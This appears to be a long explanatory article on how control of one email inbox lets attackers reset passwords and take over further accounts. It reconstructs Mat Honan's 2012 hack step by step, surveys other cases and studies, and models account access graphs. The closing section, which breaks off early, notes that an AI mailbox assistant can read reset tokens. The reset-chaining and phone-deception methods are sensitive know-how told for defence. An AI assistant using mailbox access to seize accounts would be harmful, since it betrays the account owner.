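Banks and other financial services often ask for more than an emailed token to reset a password. None of the six financial websites that Li and colleagues examined allowed a reset by email alone. Most required two or three kinds of proof, such as access to a mailbox and a piece of private information. The sample was very small, partly because most online banks only open accounts for existing customers.

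Many of the sites that asked Amft and colleagues for identity documents dealt in cryptocurrency or payments, or sold domain names and web hosting. But similar sites in the same study let the researchers back in without documents, usually after they showed they could read the registered mailbox. A site that handles money may therefore be no stricter than one that doesn't.

Wang and colleagues assumed that an attacker could find out the owner's date of birth, driver's licence number and Social Security number, so they did not count these as extra factors. The 44 sites they counted as open to email alone may therefore include some where an intruder would still have to find this information, such as a bank that asks for an emailed code and a Social Security number.

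A mailbox sometimes contains the information a bank asks for to confirm a customer's identity. Li and colleagues cite a study by Egelman and colleagues that found a Social Security number in 20% of people's main email archives and a credit card number in 16%. An intruder who can search old messages may then be able to answer the bank's questions.

Getting into a shopping account does not always let an intruder spend the owner's money. When Li and colleagues checked, Amazon asked for the full payment details again before sending an order to a new address, and Walmart and Gap asked for the card's security code. eBay let users change the delivery address without a further check. All of these accounts still exposed personal information, such as the owner's name, address and past orders.

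End-to-end encryption can protect data even after an intruder has taken over the account. The data can be unlocked only with the user's own keys, and the service has no copy of them. If the key depends on the old password, resetting the password lets the intruder log in but not read what the owner stored before. Some services offer a recovery key that unlocks this data after a reset, which the user is supposed to keep somewhere safe. If the owner emailed the recovery key to themselves, an intruder who controls the mailbox can find it and read the data.

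## Takeovers that ran through a mailbox

On 3 August 2012, strangers took over the Amazon, Apple, Google and Twitter accounts of Mat Honan, a writer for the technology magazine *Wired*. They persuaded support staff at Amazon and Apple to help them, then used emailed password resets to get into the Google and Twitter accounts. This is probably the best-documented reset chain, a series of takeovers in which each account gives the attacker what they need to reset the next.

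In *How Apple and Amazon Security Flaws Led to My Epic Hacking*, Honan (2012) reconstructed the attack from Apple's support records, the messages in his mailbox and conversations with one of the attackers. The attacker, who called himself Phobia and said he was 19, explained the method after Honan promised not to press charges. His account alone would be weak evidence, but Honan's colleagues repeated the Amazon part of the method twice within minutes and used the Apple part to get into a different account.

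### What the attackers wanted

The attackers wanted Honan's Twitter username, @mat. Phobia said he had nothing against Honan and just liked the name. Honan told ProPublica that the group collected short usernames, which earned their holders respect even if they soon lost them. He suspected that his roughly 14,000 followers had also attracted the attackers, although they claimed not to have known he was a journalist.

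They began with his Twitter profile, which linked to his personal website, where they found his Gmail address. Phobia guessed that the Twitter account used the same address. He typed it into Google's account recovery page, which displayed a partly hidden recovery address, m••••n@me.com. The missing letters were easy to guess. More importantly, me.com was an Apple mail service, and the attackers already knew how to get into Apple accounts.

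Apple's support staff would issue a temporary password to a caller who gave the customer's email address, billing address and the last four digits of a payment card. The attackers found the billing address in the public registration record for Honan's web domain. They went to Amazon for the four digits.

According to Phobia, a partner phoned Amazon, posed as Honan and added a new card number to his account. In a second call, the partner claimed to have lost access and gave that same card number as proof of identity. Amazon then added an email address that the attackers controlled. They had a password reset sent there, logged in and read the last four digits of Honan's real cards.

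### Forty minutes on a Friday afternoon

Honan does not give a time for the calls to Amazon. The rest of the sequence, in Pacific time, took less than 40 minutes:

- **4:33 p.m.:** Someone phoned Apple's support line, claimed to be Honan and said he couldn't get into his me.com mail. The caller could not answer Honan's security questions but had the billing address and the four digits, so Apple issued a temporary password.
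- **4:50:** A message about resetting the Apple password reached the me.com mailbox. The attackers moved it to the trash and used its link to set a permanent password.
- **4:52:** Google's reset message arrived in the same mailbox.
- **4:54:** Another message confirmed that the Google password had changed.
- **5:00:** The attackers erased Honan's iPhone remotely.
- **5:01:** They erased his iPad.
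- **5:02:** They reset his Twitter password.
- **5:05:** They erased his MacBook. At around this time they also deleted his Google account, with eight years of messages in it.
- **5:10:** Honan phoned Apple.
- **5:12:** The attackers posted on @mat to take credit.

In an earlier version, quoted in the magazine New Statesman, Honan said the Twitter takeover came a few minutes after the last device was erased. Both versions give the same times for the Apple and Google resets.

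Honan noticed a problem at about 5 p.m., when his phone switched itself off. He thought it was a software fault until his laptop asked for a four-digit PIN that he had never set. By then the attackers had controlled his Google account for several minutes. He spent 90 minutes on the phone to Apple, partly because the support agent had misheard his name and was looking at the account of a Mr Herman, whose security questions Honan couldn't answer.

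The attackers spent the next couple of hours posting racist and homophobic messages. They also posted on the Twitter account of Gizmodo, a technology blog where Honan used to work. That account had more than 400,000 followers, according to Silicon Republic's *Amazon and Apple make security changes following hack attack on Wired reporter* (2012). The attackers needed no further reset to reach it, because Honan had once linked it to his own account so that he could switch between them without logging in again. After he left Gizmodo, he no longer had the access to remove the link, and Gizmodo didn't know it existed.

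The attackers erased Honan's devices with Apple's "Find My" service, which lets an owner locate a lost device or wipe a stolen one. Whoever orders the wipe chooses a PIN that can stop it, so Honan did not have it. He believed they wiped his MacBook only to keep him from getting back into his accounts. The MacBook held his only copies of photographs from his daughter's first year.

Honan soon recovered his Google account using Google's online tools, but he told NPR (2012) that he had not yet recovered any data from the Mac. VentureBeat later reported that a data recovery company had salvaged the files he valued most.

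### Email resets and telephone deception

Only some of these steps depended on email:

| What the attackers gained | What they had to show | Method |
|---|---|---|
| A new email address on the Amazon account | Name, billing address and a card number they had added | Telephone |
| The Amazon password | A reset message sent to their own address | Email reset |
| The me.com mailbox | Billing address and four card digits | Telephone |
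| A permanent Apple password | A link sent to the me.com mailbox | Email reset |
| The Google account | A reset message sent to the me.com mailbox | Email reset |
| The Twitter account | A reset, presumably sent to the Gmail mailbox | Email reset |
| Gizmodo's Twitter account | Nothing further | Linked login |
| The power to erase three devices | The Apple password | Ordinary login |

The attackers deceived staff at two companies, Amazon and Apple. At Google and Twitter, they appear to have used only automated procedures, which worked as designed. They reached the Twitter account 12 minutes after they could read the me.com mailbox and had begun resetting passwords through it.

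The order also shows why a mailbox can be more useful to an attacker than to its owner. Honan hardly used his me.com address, but he had kept it as a backup for Gmail, so it gave control of an account he used every day.

### Which missing link would have stopped it

Honan believed that the attack would have ended at Google's recovery page if he had turned on two-factor authentication for his Google account, or if his recovery address had not been with Apple. With two-factor authentication on, the page would not have shown Phobia the me.com address. Two days after publishing the article, however, he told ProPublica that two-factor authentication would have protected his Google account but not his Apple account.

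Both statements can be true. The second factor would probably have kept these attackers, who were looking for an easy target, from finding the route to Apple, but it would not have closed that route. Honan used "mhonan" at Gmail, me.com and *Wired*, so an attacker who tried the same name at Apple could still have phoned support, entered the mailbox and erased his devices. His Google and Twitter accounts, however, would have been much safer.

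Honan later said he should have had a recovery address used for nothing else. That would also have separated his Google account from his Apple account, though it would not have made Apple any harder to deceive.

Amazon was a less important link because the attackers could have found the four card digits elsewhere. Honan pointed out that anyone who takes a pizza order by phone hears the full card number and the customer's address. Hiding his street address would have helped even less, since commercial people-search sites also listed such addresses.

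Apple's decision at 4:33 to help a caller who couldn't answer the security questions was probably the step that mattered most. If the support agent had refused, the attackers would have had no mailbox to receive the Google reset and no way to erase the devices. They might have found another way in, but nothing in Honan's account suggests they had one ready.

Apple told *Wired* that staff had not completely followed its internal policies, which would make the decision one agent's mistake. Honan doubted this because Apple support staff had twice told him that they needed only the address and the four digits. The same method also worked for his colleagues on the Monday, so either the policy was weak or staff routinely broke it.

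A more attentive owner would probably not have stopped the attack. The reset message from Google came only two minutes after the first one at Apple, which the attackers trashed immediately. Backups would have saved the photographs but none of the accounts. Honan wished he had not enabled remote wiping on his laptop, and he thought Apple should have owners choose the PIN when they turn the feature on. He later heard from someone whose former husband had used a remote wipe against them.

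Scientific American's *How the iCloud Hack Happened and How to Avoid Being Next* blamed Apple and Amazon but judged Google favorably because it had offered a protection that Honan did not use. That judgment is a little generous, since Google's recovery page showed a stranger which company hosted the backup mailbox and enough of the address to guess the rest.

### What Amazon and Apple changed

Amazon acted first and, on 6 August, the day Honan's article appeared, stopped letting callers change the card details or email address on an account, according to iTnews' *Amazon closes social security hole after journo hack*. Gizmodo's *Amazon Says It Closed Its Glaring Authentication Hack Exploit* noted that an intruder could also have deleted every card on a customer's account.

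Apple temporarily stopped resetting passwords by phone and told Prince (2012, *Apple, Amazon Change Security Policies After Hack of Journalist's Accounts*) that callers would face stronger identity checks when the service resumed. In the meantime, customers had to use Apple's website, which either emailed a reset to an alternate address on record or asked security questions.

Silicon Republic called the changes a quick fix. They blocked the two steps done by telephone, which were the worst failures in the case. But in the interim Apple sent more people through emailed resets, the method the attackers had used to get from Apple to Google and then to Twitter. Anyone who got into a similar backup mailbox another way could still have done the same.

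### Other well-known takeovers

Sometimes an attacker wants only the messages in the mailbox. In September 2008, David Kernell, a university student, got into the Yahoo mailbox of Sarah Palin, then the Republican candidate for US vice president. He reset the password by answering security questions about details such as her date of birth and where she had met her husband, which he could look up because she was famous. He posted some of the contents online but is not known to have used the mailbox to take over other accounts. A court later sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

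The 2009 break-in at Twitter began with an employee's personal Gmail account. TechCrunch, a technology news site, reported that the account's recovery address was a lapsed Hotmail address. The intruder registered that address, received the reset message and got into Gmail. He then searched the old mail for a password that another website had sent in plain text, and changed the Gmail password to match it. This was apparently the employee's usual password, because the employee noticed nothing. The employee had reused it for a work account, which the intruder also got into, and he went on to collect internal company documents.

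Cloudflare protects websites and directs traffic to them. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that in June 2012 an attacker got into his personal Gmail account by having a recovery code delivered to his voicemail. That account was the recovery address for his work mailbox, which had two-factor authentication, but a flaw in Google's recovery procedure let the attacker get around it. At the time, Cloudflare sent copies of customers' password reset messages to some of its administrators. The attacker requested a reset for the message board 4chan's Cloudflare account, read the token in the company's mail and redirected 4chan's visitors to another site.

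Cloudflare had let its staff read other people's reset tokens, so one executive's recovery address put customers such as 4chan at risk, even though 4chan's own mailbox was never involved. The case is also a reason to be less confident that two-factor authentication on Honan's Google account would have protected him. Two months before his accounts were taken over, a second factor at Google had failed because the recovery procedure did not enforce it.

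Naoki Hiroshima, a software developer, lost the Twitter username @N in January 2014 after an attacker took over his internet domain. By Hiroshima's account, the attacker persuaded staff at GoDaddy, where the domain was registered, to hand over control. The attacker said he got the last four digits of Hiroshima's card from PayPal, which PayPal denied. The attacker could now redirect the domain's mail, but a change of mail server takes time to spread across the internet, and Twitter's reset messages did not reach him. Hiroshima used the delay to move his Twitter account to a different email address.

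Control of the domain had not produced a reset token in time, so the attacker turned to extortion. He threatened the domains and websites he now controlled, and Hiroshima gave up @N to get them back. Twitter returned the username the following month.

A 2025 case shows a newer way into a well-protected mailbox. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described how attackers posing as US officials persuaded Keir Giles, a British specialist on Russia, to create app-specific passwords and send them to the attackers. These passwords let older mail programs log in without a second factor. Bursztein, Benko and colleagues had warned in *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (2014) that criminals could obtain such passwords by deception. Giles's attackers were apparently interested in his correspondence, and as with Palin, no chain of resets was publicly known.

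### Why these are the cases we know

Most of these victims were already prominent or had an audience. Honan could tell his story in *Wired*, and Prince on a company blog that programmers read. Honan heard from other people who had been hacked in the same way, at least one of them by the same group. Amazon and Apple had not closed the gaps after those attacks, but his article led them to do so within days. He told ProPublica he hoped that his being a technology reporter had helped bring about the changes.

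Some kinds of attack are also more likely to be reported than others. A stolen three-letter username or an erased laptop makes a good story, while a thief who only reads a bank statement may never be discovered. Attempts that fail at the first step rarely become news. The famous cases are therefore good evidence that reset chains happen and of how they work, but almost no evidence of how common they are.

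### What intruders usually do inside a mailbox

Bursztein and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, studied hijackings that people carried out by hand between 2011 and 2014. They excluded attacks by automated networks, anyone who knew the victim, and anyone with physical access to the victim's devices. In 2012 and 2013, Google saw about nine such cases a day per million active users. If that rate held all year and each case involved a different person, roughly 3,300 users per million, or about one in 300, would be hijacked in a year, though the researchers call such cases exceedingly rare.

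The intruders mostly looked for money. They spent an average of three minutes deciding whether an account was worth exploiting, usually by searching the mail, and left if it was not. They spent another 15 to 20 minutes on a promising account. The most common search term was "wire transfer", at 14.4% of searches, followed by "bank" at 11.9%. Among the most frequent terms, financial ones made up about 55% of searches, and those related to other accounts, such as "password", "amazon" and "paypal", made up about 2%.

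Bursztein and colleagues explained the low figure by the fact that most websites use resets, so a mailbox holds few old passwords worth searching for. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how often intruders used resets, or of how much interest they had in the victim's other accounts.

The most common observable form of exploitation was a scam on the victim's contacts. The hijacker wrote as the owner, often claiming to have been robbed abroad, and asked for a loan. Other hijackers sent the contacts fake login pages. Over the next 60 days, 3,000 people randomly sampled from victims' contact lists had their accounts hijacked at 36 times the rate of 3,000 ordinary active users. So these attacks did spread to other accounts, but the documented method was to exploit the trust of friends and colleagues.

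Many hijackers also tried to keep control of the mailbox or hide their activity. In a sample of 575 accounts from November 2012, hijackers had set up forwarding rules in 15% and had changed the reply-to address in 26% so that replies went to them. Their methods shifted as Google improved its recovery process. In October 2011, hijackers who changed the password also mass-deleted the owner's mail in 46% of cases. By November 2012, after Google had begun offering to restore deleted messages, the figure was 1.6%. Over the same period, the share of cases in which hijackers changed the recovery options fell from 60% to 21%.

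Half of the owners in a sample of 5,000 successful recoveries got their accounts back within 13 hours, and 22% within one hour. Attackers as fast as Honan's would have finished before most of these owners regained control. Google also estimated in 2014 that 7% of its users' recovery addresses had become available to new owners, so the weakness behind the Twitter break-in was still widespread five years later.

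The 575 accounts came from owners who had noticed something wrong and asked Google for help, so the sample leaves out intruders who stayed hidden. In *What Happens After You Are Pwnd*, Onaolapo, Mariconti and Stringhini (2016) avoided this problem by creating 100 decoy Gmail accounts filled with altered emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. They leaked the passwords through public text-sharing sites, criminal forums and password-stealing software. Hidden scripts recorded what visitors did over about seven months.

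They counted 326 separate accesses, which they sorted into four overlapping groups:

- **Looking only:** 224 accesses, or 69%, in which the visitor logged in and did nothing else.
- **Searching for valuables:** 82 accesses, or 25%.
- **Changing the password:** 36 accesses, or 11%.
- **Sending mail:** eight accounts recorded this, and every sender also searched the mailbox or changed its password.

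Intruders who got their passwords from the password-stealing software never locked the owner out. They also hid their browser details, and nearly all connected through the anonymity network Tor. An owner would have had little chance of noticing them. One visitor used a decoy address to register on a forum for trading stolen card details, and the confirmation message went to the decoy mailbox. Control of a mailbox can evidently help someone open new accounts in another person's name as well as enter existing ones.

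The decoy accounts received no new mail during the experiment, so experienced criminals may have recognised them as fake, which may partly explain why a large share of visitors only looked. Google had also switched off its checks on suspicious logins for these accounts, and Onaolapo and colleagues say that most of the visits would otherwise have failed. The proportions would therefore probably differ among intruders who can get past a provider's defences.

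Neither study counted how many intruders reset passwords on other accounts. The decoys belonged to invented people, who presumably had few outside accounts to reset, and Onaolapo and colleagues could no longer track an intruder who changed the decoy's password. A follow-up by Bernard-Jones, Onaolapo and Stringhini (2017) planted messages about fake bank accounts in 15 of 30 new decoys, but its purpose was to learn how language affects an intruder's search for sensitive information. A mail provider could make a better estimate by counting the reset messages that arrive and are opened while a hijacker is logged in. Bursztein and colleagues had access to Google's records but did not report such a count.

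## How one reset leads to the next

The people who wanted Mat Honan's Twitter username went through his Amazon, Apple and Google accounts to get it. Studying the security of any one account would not have revealed that route. To work out how far control of a mailbox reaches, we have to look at all of a person's accounts together and trace how access to one can help someone get into another.

### A map of one person's accounts

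In *User account access graphs* (2019), Hammann, Radomirović and colleagues introduced such a map, the account access graph. Each account, device and credential is a point, or vertex, on the map. An arrow runs from one vertex to another if the first helps someone get into the second. A password has an arrow to the account it opens, and a mailbox has an arrow to each account that sends reset tokens there.

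The arrows are coloured because some accounts need several things at once. If two arrows of the same colour arrive at a vertex, a person needs both of their starting points, while arrows of different colours are alternatives. For example, a phone that unlocks with either a fingerprint or a PIN has two blue arrows, from the locked phone and the fingerprint, and two red arrows, from the locked phone and the PIN. The colours matter only where the arrows arrive, so a blue arrow into the phone is unrelated to a blue arrow into the bank account.

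In symbols, the graph is G = (V, E, C), where V is the set of vertices, C is the set of colours, and E is the set of arrows:

E ⊆ V × V × C

Each arrow therefore consists of a starting vertex, an end vertex and a colour. Wang and colleagues used the same "and" and "or" in their formulas for individual sites. The graph joins the rules of all a person's accounts, so what one rule produces can satisfy another.

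Take an invented person, Ruth, who has eight accounts and one phone:

| Account | Usual way in | Other ways in |
|---|---|---|
| Main mailbox | Its password | Old mailbox, or the unlocked phone |
| Old mailbox | Its password | Main mailbox |
| Photo site | Its password | Old mailbox |
| Cloud storage | Its password | Main mailbox |
| Social network | Its password | Main mailbox |
| Ticket shop | Social network | None |
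| Pension | Its password | Main mailbox and National Insurance number |
| Bank | Its password and text messages | Main mailbox and text messages |

Each of the two mailboxes is the recovery address for the other. Ruth joined the photo site years ago and never updated her email address there. The ticket shop uses single sign-on, so she logs in through the social network. Her cloud storage holds a scanned letter with her National Insurance number, a British identifier much like a US Social Security number. Anyone with her phone and its PIN can get into her text messages and an open mail app. For simplicity, the map counts anyone who can read a mailbox as controlling it.

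### Backdoors

Hammann and colleagues say that an account has a backdoor, with respect to a particular attacker, if that attacker can get in by using at least one recovery method but not through the usual login methods alone. The recovery method may belong to the account itself or to another account connected to it. In most other writing about computers, a backdoor is a hidden way in that somebody planted on purpose.

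Whether an account has a backdoor depends on the attacker. Hammann and colleagues consider four kinds: those who can read the victim's text messages, those who can obtain passwords, those who can work out weak secrets such as the answers to security questions, and those who steal devices but know no secrets. A mailbox that opens with a password and allows recovery by text message has a backdoor for an attacker who can read the texts, but not for one who can obtain the password and log in normally. An account without a backdoor can therefore still be unsafe, because its usual login may be easy to get through.

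Backdoors are also transitive, meaning that access to one account can lead to another through the accounts in between. An intruder who controls only Ruth's old mailbox can use it to reset the password for her main mailbox, use the main mailbox to reset her social network password, and then log in to the ticket shop through the social network. This works even though the ticket shop has no password to steal or reset.

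The ticket shop accepts any valid login from the social network and cannot check how the visitor obtained it. When one account serves as a credential for another, any way into the first is also a way into the second, and so on for each further account in the chain. The way Ruth set up her mailboxes therefore creates a backdoor into her ticket shop account, even though the shop never sends her a reset token.

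### Working out what a mailbox reaches

Finding everything an intruder could reach takes a simple procedure:

1. List everything the intruder holds at the start.
2. Look at each vertex that is not on the list. Add it if the list already contains everything needed for at least one way in.
3. Repeat the second step with the longer list, and stop when a round adds nothing.

If Sₖ is the list after round k, the next list is

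Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ {v : for some colour c at v, every arrow of colour c into v starts in Sₖ}

The procedure must end, because each round except the last adds at least one vertex and the map has a limited number of them. The order in which we check the vertices doesn't change the result, because gaining one vertex never closes a route to another. Ismail, Symeonidou and Suchanek had already used an equivalent method in *DIVINA* (2015), writing the connections between accounts as logical rules of the form "if all of these, then this".

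Here is the result for an intruder who starts with Ruth's old mailbox:

| Round | Added | Everything held |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Old mailbox | Old mailbox |
| 1 | Main mailbox, photo site | Old mailbox, main mailbox, photo site |
| 2 | Cloud storage, social network | Old mailbox, main mailbox, photo site, cloud storage, social network |
| 3 | National Insurance number, ticket shop | Old mailbox, main mailbox, photo site, cloud storage, social network, National Insurance number, ticket shop |
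| 4 | Pension | Old mailbox, main mailbox, photo site, cloud storage, social network, National Insurance number, ticket shop, pension |
| 5 | Nothing | No change |

The intruder ends up with seven of the eight accounts. The pension provider asks for more than an emailed token, but this only delays the intruder until they read the letter in the cloud storage. The intruder can't get into the bank account because they have no way to get Ruth's text messages.

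Now suppose Ruth stops using the old mailbox as the recovery address for the main one, which removes only one arrow. The intruder gains the photo site in the first round and nothing in the second, so they reach two accounts instead of seven.

Removing other arrows would achieve much less. If Ruth deleted the scanned letter, she would protect only the pension. If she removed the arrow in the other direction, so that the main mailbox could no longer be used to recover the old one, this intruder would still reach all seven accounts. Cutting the arrow from the old mailbox would not protect any of the seven from somebody who starts in the main mailbox.

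A thief with the unlocked phone does better than either, getting the main mailbox and the text messages in the first round, the bank in the second, and all eight accounts by the end of the fourth.

### Counting keys

Ismail and colleagues turn this kind of analysis into a score. They define a key as anything that no rule produces, such as a password that Ruth has only in her head. An account's security level is the smallest number of keys that would let an attacker reach it. Seven of Ruth's accounts have a level of one, because the old mailbox's password is enough to reach them. Her bank account has a level of two, because a thief needs her phone and its PIN. The bank's login page requires a password and a texted code, but a thief who has unlocked the phone can read both the code and the email needed to reset the password. When Ismail and colleagues modelled real services, including Gmail,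 Amazon and Apple, they found no account with a level above three.

Suppose a Gmail account has one password, and any of three other mailboxes, each with a different password, can be used to reset it. The owner can forget any three of the four passwords and still get into the account, but an attacker needs only one of them. Adding another recovery mailbox makes the owner less likely to be locked out but gives an attacker another mailbox to target.

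Ruth faces the same trade-off. Once she has removed the old mailbox as a recovery address, she could be locked out if she forgets her main password, unless the mail app on her phone is still logged in and lets her change the password. In the conference abstract *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs*, Radomirović (2025) notes that people have lost access to important accounts and cryptocurrency wallets because connections were missing, and that other combinations of connections have enabled takeovers.

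### What real set-ups look like

Hammann and colleagues interviewed 20 people in February and March 2020 and produced a graph for each. The graphs had between 30 and 59 vertices, although the researchers did not try to list every account. Seven of the graphs contained cycles, nine in all, where a cycle is a set of arrows that leads back to where it began. In five of the nine, each vertex was enough by itself to open the next, so an intruder who got into any part of the cycle could reach the rest. Three of those five consisted of mailboxes at two providers that could be used to recover each other, as Ruth's can.

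To find out which vertices mattered most, the researchers gave each one a centrality score. They first listed every minimal set of vertices that would give access to a target. A vertex then scored 1 for each set in which it stood alone, 1/2 for each set it shared with one other vertex, 1/3 for each set of three, and so on. One participant's bank PIN opened only the bank account, and scored

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 2 1/6

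The first 1 is there because every vertex gives access to itself. A device, most often a phone, had the highest score in 14 of the 20 set-ups, because phones and computers stay logged in to mailboxes and store passwords. One participant who saw their graph said that "everything is almost accessible if they have your phone".

When accounts give access to each other in a cycle, an intruder who gets into one can reach the others and whatever they unlock, which can make every account attached to the cycle more important. One participant kept three mailboxes, one for important matters, one for university and one for social media and creative work. Two of them gave access to each other, which undid part of the separation. The same person had a second cycle, in which a password manager stored the password to a cloud account, and the cloud account stored the password manager's encrypted file. Opening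 that file also required a master password that was stored nowhere else, so access to the cloud account alone did not open the password manager.

The automated analysis found backdoors for attackers who could read text messages, since many participants used texts to recover accounts. It also found some for phone thieves, but none for attackers who could only work out weak secrets. A few participants had accounts with security questions, but the questions were often one step of a longer recovery process.

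For *How Do Users Chain Email Accounts Together?* (2021), Kraus, Švidroňová and Stobert asked 23 students at a Central European university to log in to all their email accounts and write down the recovery and forwarding settings. The students had 138 mailboxes, an average of six each, and could no longer open 29 of them. The researchers drew 27 maps of connected mailboxes, with two to eight on each.

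Kraus and colleagues sorted the connections into lines, stars (several mailboxes with the same recovery address) and loops. They consider loops the most worrying because an intruder in either mailbox can find the other in the settings and reset its password. Seven students had a loop. In two of the seven, two-factor authentication protected the central mailbox, and the researchers did not count those loops as a problem.

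A line of recovery addresses, with no loop, can be just as dangerous to an important mailbox. On four maps, the final recovery address was a mailbox that the student considered unimportant. Anyone who broke into it could start working back towards the important ones. Honan's backup address was of this kind. In a loop, the important mailbox can also be used to reset the password of the unimportant one, so an intruder who starts with either one can take both and leave the owner with neither to recover from.

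Another eight maps ended in a mailbox that the student could not open, and three ended in someone else's mailbox. Kraus and colleagues mainly see the inaccessible mailboxes as a problem for students trying to recover an account. An intruder could also exploit one if the mail provider lets a stranger register the abandoned address. None of the maps ended in a school or work mailbox, even though a student or employee can often recover one by showing identification at an office.

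Twenty-one of the 23 students said they had added a recovery address because the mail provider asked them to. Only five maps had no apparent weakness, and those belonged to students who had protected their important mailboxes with two-factor authentication.

Both studies had small groups of young participants, so the exact proportions may not apply to other people. Still, about a third of the participants in each study had a cycle or loop, and most of them had never seen their accounts laid out this way. Kraus and colleagues say they can't tell from their results how likely anyone is to exploit these connections.

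A larger survey, Büttner and Gruschka's *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings on the Security* (2024), covered only Google and Apple accounts. Büttner and Gruschka built graphs from 185 people's descriptions of their settings in January 2023. They rated the security of passwords as low, texted codes and authenticator apps as medium, and physical security keys as high. A way into an account that required several credentials got the rating of the strongest one, and an account with several ways in got the rating of the weakest.

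One study of Google and Apple accounts had no data on how well each person had protected their recovery mailbox, so it gave all such mailboxes a low security rating. That makes sense as a worst case, but it means that adding even a well-protected recovery mailbox would lower an account's score. The study found significant differences in security between Google and Apple accounts. It also found that many people would lose access to an account if they lost a single device, so removing every recovery connection would be poor general advice.

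### Chains that run through personal data

Some accounts, like Ruth's pension, require information as well as a code for a reset. In *SMS Goes Nuclear*, Jin, Ji and colleagues (2021) studied how often one account displays the information that another asks for. They opened test accounts at 201 popular internet services, including many Chinese ones, and recorded 405 ways to log in or reset a password, along with the personal details visible after login. Their software, ActFort, drew an arrow between two accounts whenever one displayed something the other required.

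Accounts on 49% of the websites and 75% of the mobile apps displayed the user's real name, and accounts on 12% of the websites and 41% of the apps displayed a national identity number. No service showed a full bank card number, but different services hid different digits, so a person with access to several accounts could piece together more of the number than any one account displayed.

Jin and colleagues then assumed an attacker who knew the victim's phone number and could read their text messages. ActFort used much the same procedure as in Ruth's example, adding the personal data from each account to the attacker's list and checking again. These are the shares of services the attacker could reach:

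| Route | Websites | Mobile apps |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 74% | 76% |
| Through one other account | 10% | 26% |
| Through two other accounts, each sufficient for the next step | 5% | 21% |
| Through two layers of accounts, some supplying only part of what was needed | 3% | 9% |
| Not at all | 4% | 2% |

Some services appear in more than one row because they offer several ways in. The percentages for apps don't seem to be based on the same total, so they are best read as rough figures. About three-quarters of the services could be taken over without a chain, and nearly all could be taken over once chains were included.

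The attacker in this study starts with access to text messages, so the table doesn't show how far an attacker could get with only a mailbox. Jin and colleagues say the same analysis would work starting from emailed codes, but they did not carry it out. They found that emailed codes and links were the second most common way to prove identity, after texted codes, and they call email accounts a gateway to most of the weaknesses they found. All four mail services they examined, including Gmail and Outlook, accepted a texted code alone.

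This can undo a check that appears to need two separate things. At the time, PayPal required both an emailed and a texted code to reset a password. Using E for access to email, S for access to text messages and X for the PayPal account, its rule was

X ⇐ E ∧ S

The researchers' Gmail account, however, could be opened by text message:

E ⇐ S

Replacing E with S in PayPal's rule leaves

X ⇐ S

Each company may have considered its own procedure reasonable. The weakness appears only when somebody uses the two together.

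National identity numbers caused a similar problem. The payment app Alipay asked for one along with a texted code, and the travel agency Ctrip showed the number to anyone who logged in with a texted code. Jin and colleagues tried these chains on their own accounts, and they warn that some of the services may have changed since.

### When an intruder changes the map

So far the arrows in the graph have been fixed. In practice, an intruder who gets into an account can change its settings, which can change the arrows. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, 2024) extends the graph to allow for this.

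*PyTac* (Cooper, 2024), a University of Edinburgh student project that turned the extension into software, explains how it works. Each vertex now carries a list of the people who have access to it. Operations can add or remove a person, an arrow or a whole account, and short programs called tactics combine these operations. A tactic can run steps in order, try a second step if the first fails, or check that a condition holds before going on.

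The extended map can describe a SIM swap, in which a phone company moves a victim's number to somebody else's SIM card. On the original map, the arrow to Ruth's text messages starts at her own phone, so an attacker has to get hold of that phone. On the extended map, the swap removes that arrow and adds one from the attacker's phone.

The order of events now matters too. Suppose the intruder has reached Ruth's main mailbox from the old one, and Ruth notices. If she secures both mailboxes first, the intruder loses access but still knows anything they have already read, such as her National Insurance number. If the intruder first changes the passwords and the main mailbox's recovery address, Ruth may be unable to get back into either mailbox or reset the accounts that depend on them. Both outcomes start from the same map, with the same people in the same accounts, so the original procedure would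 give the same result for both.

Arnaboldi and colleagues apply their method to attacks publicised in 2023, including phone thefts in which the thief knew the PIN. On an iPhone, that PIN gave access to several other accounts. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* notes in an appendix that Android owners can lock individual apps, often with a separate PIN. A separate PIN removes the arrow from the phone to the app, but only for owners who have set one up.

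### Effort, detection and delay

An arrow shows that a step is possible, without any indication of how hard it is. On Ruth's map, clicking a reset link for the photo site takes one round, and so would stealing her phone and learning its PIN. Ismail and colleagues tried to account for effort with game theory. In their model, an attacker who needs several keys will make an attempt only if

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × W > C

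Each q is the chance of getting one of the keys, W is the value of the account to the attacker, and C is the cost of trying. If an account is worth £500 and the attacker has a one in ten chance of getting the single key it needs, the attempt is worth spending up to £50 on. If the account needs two such keys, that limit falls to £5.

The calculation assumes that getting one key doesn't make it easier to get the next. That is often untrue, since a stolen phone can provide several at once. The inputs are also hard to estimate. Ismail and colleagues suggest using burglary statistics to estimate the risk of theft, and otherwise rely on common sense.

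The map also doesn't show how likely the owner is to notice an intrusion. To reach Ruth's pension from her old mailbox, the intruder has to reset three passwords, for the main mailbox, the cloud storage and the pension. Each reset could alert her. A longer chain should therefore be riskier for the intruder, although they can delete any warnings that arrive in the mailboxes they control.

A round has no fixed length, and the map doesn't distinguish fast steps from slow ones. Honan's attackers needed 12 minutes to get from his backup mailbox to his Twitter account. Some sites wait several days before they remove a second factor, and one such wait could delay every step after it.

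Some parts of a login are hard to map. Büttner and Gruschka left out Google's checks for unusual logins, because Google may ask for different proof each time, and they also left out account recovery through Apple's customer service. Leaving out the checks makes an account look easier to enter than it is, while leaving out customer service can make it look harder. Honan's attackers got into his Apple account by phoning customer service, so a map based only on his Apple settings would have missed the step that let them into the mailbox.

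A map can also be incomplete because its owner has forgotten some accounts. An ETH Zurich thesis, *Automated Mining of User Account Access Graphs*, proposes building the map automatically from the data that companies must provide on request and from the owner's email archive. Old welcome messages and receipts would reveal many accounts that an interview would miss.

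## What an AI assistant gains with mailbox permission

A mailbox assistant is an AI system that can read, and often send, a person's email. People use these assistants to find old messages, summarise long threads and draft replies. Password reset messages arrive in the same mailbox, so an assistant that can search for a flight booking can usually read a reset token too. Whether it could use that token to take over an account depends on what else it can do.

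### Permission and authority

*Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro's paper on how computer systems control access, distinguishes between permission and authority. A program's permissions determine what it may do directly to the things it can access. Its authority covers every effect it can cause, including effects through other programs.

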